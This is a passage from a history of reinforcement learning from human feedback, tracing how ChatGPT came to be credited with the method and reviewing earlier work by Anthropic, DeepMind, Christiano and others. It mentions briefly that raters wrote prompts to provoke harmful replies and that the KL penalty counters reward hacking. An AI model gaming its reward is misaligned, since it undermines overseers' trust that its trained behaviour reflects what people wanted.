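By then OpenAI was not the only company using RLHF to train conversational assistants. Dario Amodei, who had worked on OpenAI's papers of 2017, 2019 and 2020, now led Anthropic, which published *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) in April. Anthropic collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness and let its raters decide what the two words meant. According to its later paper *Constitutional AI* (2022), the raters wrote prompts likely to draw out harmful replies for the harmlessness comparisons. A model trained on helpfulness alone was far easier to provoke into harmful answers than one trained on both, which was still very helpful. Training on both therefore addressed the weakness that Ouyang and colleagues had found in InstructGPT.

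*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (September 2022) described Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot also trained with RLHF. Raters judged which reply was better and whether Sparrow had broken specific rules. Sparrow could search Google and show the results as evidence for its answer, which raters could use to check factual claims. Neither Anthropic nor DeepMind had released its assistant to the public when ChatGPT appeared.

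## How ChatGPT came to be credited

RLHF was already several years old when OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and OpenAI did not present it as a new method. In its post of 30 November 2022, OpenAI called ChatGPT a "sibling model to InstructGPT" and reported only "slight differences in the data collection setup". It attributed the chatbot's wordiness partly to over-optimization, which it described as a well-known problem, and cited the 2020 summarization paper. The people it thanked included Jan Leike, who had co-written the 2017 paper, and Long Ouyang, the first author of the InstructGPT paper.

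### What was new in November 2022

OpenAI trained ChatGPT with the same method as InstructGPT but added new dialogue data. Its trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and could consult replies suggested by a model. OpenAI converted the InstructGPT data into dialogue form, combined it with these conversations, and used the mixture for supervised fine-tuning. To collect comparisons, it took conversations between trainers and the chatbot, picked one of the chatbot's messages at random, and generated several alternatives for the trainers to rank. The reward model therefore learned what people wanted from a reply in the middle of a conversation. OpenAI then trained the policy with PPO and repeated the process several times.

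The model underneath was also newer than GPT-3. It came from a series called GPT-3.5, which had finished training in early 2022.

OpenAI also put ChatGPT on a free web page with a chat window, where anyone could use it without writing code. The company hoped users would report faulty answers and ran a contest for the best feedback, with prizes of up to $500 in API credits.

In *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, an MIT Technology Review article by Heaven (2023), four people who worked on ChatGPT described it in similar terms. Liam Fedus, an OpenAI scientist, said the team had added conversational data to a similar training method and "tuned the training process a bit", so they "didn't want to oversell it as a big fundamental advance". He said the conversational data turned out to help a great deal. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that ChatGPT's scores on standard benchmarks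 did not differ much from those of earlier models, but that it was easier to use and better at working out what people meant. Leike pointed out that the same basic models had been on the API for almost a year.

None of them had expected the response, and Leike told Heaven that the team still didn't understand why ChatGPT had gone viral. Their explanations of its popularity are closer to guesses. Their account of what was old and new is credible, because OpenAI had little to gain from playing down the novelty of its most successful product.

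### How RLHF became the "secret sauce"

Early reports got the history right. On launch day, Weights & Biases' *ChatGPT, OpenAI's Newest AI Model, Engages In Intelligent Dialogue* reported that ChatGPT was based on InstructGPT, which OpenAI had released in January. The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now* also reported that OpenAI had used the InstructGPT methods and added dialogue data. We can only infer how ChatGPT later came to be credited with the invention of reinforcement learning from human feedback, but articles from the following months suggest a likely explanation.

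ChatGPT reached a wider audience than the earlier versions, which, as Heaven noted, OpenAI had not pitched to the public. Software developers used those versions, and reports about InstructGPT appeared mainly in the technology press. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT reached 100 million monthly users in January 2023. It was probably the first RLHF model that most of those users had knowingly used.

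The launch post also introduced this audience to the name "Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)", which OpenAI put at the start of its description of the method. Most of the older work had used other names. Knox and Stone called their approach "shaping" and wrote of "human reinforcement". The 2017 paper and Ziegler and colleagues' 2019 paper both had "human preferences" in their titles. Someone who learned of RLHF through ChatGPT and searched for that name would probably have missed most of this work.

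Researchers have since broadened the term to cover more of the older work. Kaufmann and colleagues report that "RLHF" first meant learning from relative feedback, such as a choice between two pieces of behaviour. They now also use it for numerical scores, corrections and comments in ordinary language.

Heaven wrote that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT in a very similar way to InstructGPT, using RLHF, and called RLHF "ChatGPT's secret sauce". The New York Times used "secret ingredient" in a headline that September, and The Decoder's *AI researcher says that ChatGPT's "secret ingredient" may be holding back LLM* repeated the phrase in reporting the researcher Andrej Karpathy's criticism of RLHF. OpenAI had published the method in detail, and Anthropic and DeepMind had used it for their own assistants before ChatGPT came out, but "secret ingredient" makes it sound like something that only ChatGPT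 had.

The claim that RLHF made ChatGPT work is easily confused with the claim that RLHF was made for ChatGPT. The first is about why the product succeeded, not about which came first, but people who had never heard of either before November 2022 had little reason to make that distinction.

### What the articles claim about its origin

AssemblyAI, which sells speech-recognition software, published *How ChatGPT actually works* on 23 December 2022, just over three weeks after the launch. The company said RLHF was based on earlier academic research and included the 2017 paper in its reading list, but it also called ChatGPT the "first case of use" of RLHF in a production model. That is wrong if a paid service for developers counts as production, because OpenAI had released text-davinci-003, which was also trained with RLHF, two days before ChatGPT. The claim also conflicts with AssemblyAI's own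 guess, in the same article, that OpenAI built ChatGPT on text-davinci-003.

*The Secret Ingredient of ChatGPT Is Human Advice*, published in The New York Times on 25 September 2023, is about the influence of RLHF. The newspaper wrote that OpenAI had sharpened ChatGPT with a technique "just beginning to change the way artificial intelligence is built". That is a fair description of late 2022, but it is easy to misread as meaning that the technique was new. The newspaper also wrote that RLHF had done more than any other advance to turn chatbots into mainstream technology. It compared ChatGPT with Galactica, which Meta had released two weeks before ChatGPT and withdrew after complaints that it invented historical events. However, Meta had trained Galactica on scientific writing, so RLHF was not the only difference between the two systems.

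Some reference pages trace RLHF to InstructGPT, which came out in 2022, eight months before ChatGPT. gentic.news' *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)* lists the origin as "OpenAI, 2022-03" and credits OpenAI with pioneering the method in InstructGPT. Its timeline of products that use RLHF begins in February 2026 with GPT-5.2 Pro and omits ChatGPT, so it is a poor guide to the history. The Atopia wiki's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also says OpenAI introduced RLHF in the InstructGPT paper. In that paper, however, Ouyang and colleagues described their work as an application of RLHF and did not claim to have introduced it. Even an admiring blog post from soon after the model's release, *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, called the model the culmination of a series of papers that began in 2017.

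None of these articles says that OpenAI invented RLHF for ChatGPT. AssemblyAI's comes closest, but its claim is about the first use of RLHF in a product.

Corrections appeared almost as early as the mistakes. In December 2022, Hugging Face's *Illustrating Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)*, with Lambert as lead author, described ChatGPT as the method's "most recent success". Its reading list goes back to TAMER in 2008, and Peter Stone, who co-wrote the TAMER paper, is thanked on the page for helping to extend the list to earlier work. Hugging Face has since updated the list, adding at least one model from 2023, so the first readers may not have seen all of the older entries.

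In January 2023, TechTalks' *What is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF)?* explained that RLHF predates the first GPT model, which OpenAI released in 2018, and was not first used for language. The article also called RLHF one of the main reasons for ChatGPT's performance, which shows that a writer could give the method much of the credit for ChatGPT and still date it correctly.

### One paper, one company or one person

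Many writers who correct the claim about ChatGPT credit another single origin, usually the 2017 paper. Shekhar, in *What is Deep RL from Human Preferences?*, calls that paper "The Paper That Started RLHF" and writes that the recipe never changed afterwards. IBM's *What is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF)?* also traces the method to 2017.

That is much closer to the truth, since later RLHF papers build on this one more than on any other. But Christiano and colleagues wrote that they followed the basic approach of Akrour and colleagues. Kaufmann and colleagues trace modern RLHF to two groups, led by Akrour and Cheng, that independently introduced preference-based reinforcement learning in 2011. The method also changed after 2017. Researchers who applied it to language models started with a pretrained model and added the KL penalty, which Shekhar discusses later in the same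 article as a fix for reward hacking.

IBM also wrongly attributes the paper's savings in human effort largely to PPO. As Shekhar reports, the 2017 experiments used other RL algorithms, A2C for the Atari games and TRPO for the simulated robots. Researchers began using PPO for RLHF when they applied RLHF to language models.

IBM also calls it "OpenAI's 2017 paper", which leaves out DeepMind, where some of the authors worked. OpenAI has a stronger claim to RLHF for language models. It published the 2019, 2020 and 2022 papers and, according to Hugging Face, released the first code for the method in 2019. But it had predecessors there too, including 2017 work by Nguyen and colleagues, also listed by Hugging Face, that brought human preferences into RL for text generation.

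Paul Christiano, first author on the 2017 paper, is most often named as the inventor. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), he describes a project with many contributors. He first wrote about the idea in 2015 and joined OpenAI full time in 2017. He initially thought of testing it with feedback from a program, but Dario Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him that using real people from the start would be more convincing.

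Christiano wanted to move to language models straight away, and Alec Radford helped him build a prototype in mid-2017. It used an older kind of neural network, the LSTM, because the transformers behind GPT did not yet exist, and the results did not look good enough to pursue. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI at about that time, started a larger team in 2018, which finished the 2019 paper. When Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over and produced the summarization paper, after which, in his view, the method "seemed to be production-ready". Ryan Lowe ended up leading the effort to apply it to OpenAI's products, and that effort became InstructGPT. Christiano left at the start of 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT, and Leike took over the team. Christiano believed that Schulman's team had built ChatGPT.

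Christiano worked on RLHF as a step towards making more powerful AI systems safe, not to build a chatbot for the public. He was interested in more ambitious methods that also depended on training AI with costly human judgements. Before 2017, most of the researchers he spoke to thought such training was impractical, and RLHF was a way to show that it could be done. One method he hoped to build next was debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge which is right.

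Other histories credit a wider range of work. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) place RLHF in a longer "complex history of optimizing preferences". They argue that the method combines costs, rewards and preferences, which are different kinds of thing. Lambert's textbook divides the key work into three periods: RL on preferences up to 2018, language models from 2019 to 2022, and the "ChatGPT era" from 2023 onwards.

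### The case for crediting ChatGPT

People who credit ChatGPT can accept all of these dates. They argue that a method matters when people use it, and that ChatGPT showed how useful RLHF was and made it standard across the industry.

People disagree about how much of ChatGPT's success was due to RLHF. Two months after the launch, Christiano argued that RLHF was not yet very important commercially and that imitating good examples worked nearly as well. One reader replied that most of ChatGPT's success was due to RLHF, because it was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. Christiano answered that the underlying model had improved a good deal since GPT-3, and that the public had not noticed how capable language models had become until OpenAI offered one in an easy-to-use chat window. He thought ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only to imitate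 good dialogues.

Christiano had a reason to rate the commercial effect of his research low, because he was defending it against the charge that it had sped up dangerous AI development. The InstructGPT results also count against his estimate to some extent, since raters clearly preferred the RLHF model to one trained only by imitation. But a side-by-side test does not measure how many people would have used a slightly worse chatbot. The results also do not show whether the raters' time would have been better spent writing more example answers, as AssemblyAI pointed out in 2022.

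The reader later offered Microsoft's Bing Chat as a test case. It behaved erratically after its release in early 2023, and another forum user had guessed that Microsoft trained it without RLHF. This is weak evidence because it rests on a guess. OpenAI told Heaven only that Bing ran on a next-generation model, customized for search, that incorporated advances from ChatGPT and GPT-3.5.

ChatGPT more plausibly spread the method than invented it. In December 2022, Hugging Face knew of only one large public dataset for RLHF on a general language model, from Anthropic, and named three main open-source projects for running RLHF. By September 2023, The New York Times reported that RLHF was driving AI development across the industry. The timing is consistent with ChatGPT having caused the change, and companies had an obvious reason to copy the training of a rival that had just gained 100 million users.

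RLHF would probably have spread without ChatGPT, but more slowly. Anthropic and DeepMind had already adopted it, and Christiano thought other companies would have taken it up "sooner or later" because it became more useful as models improved.
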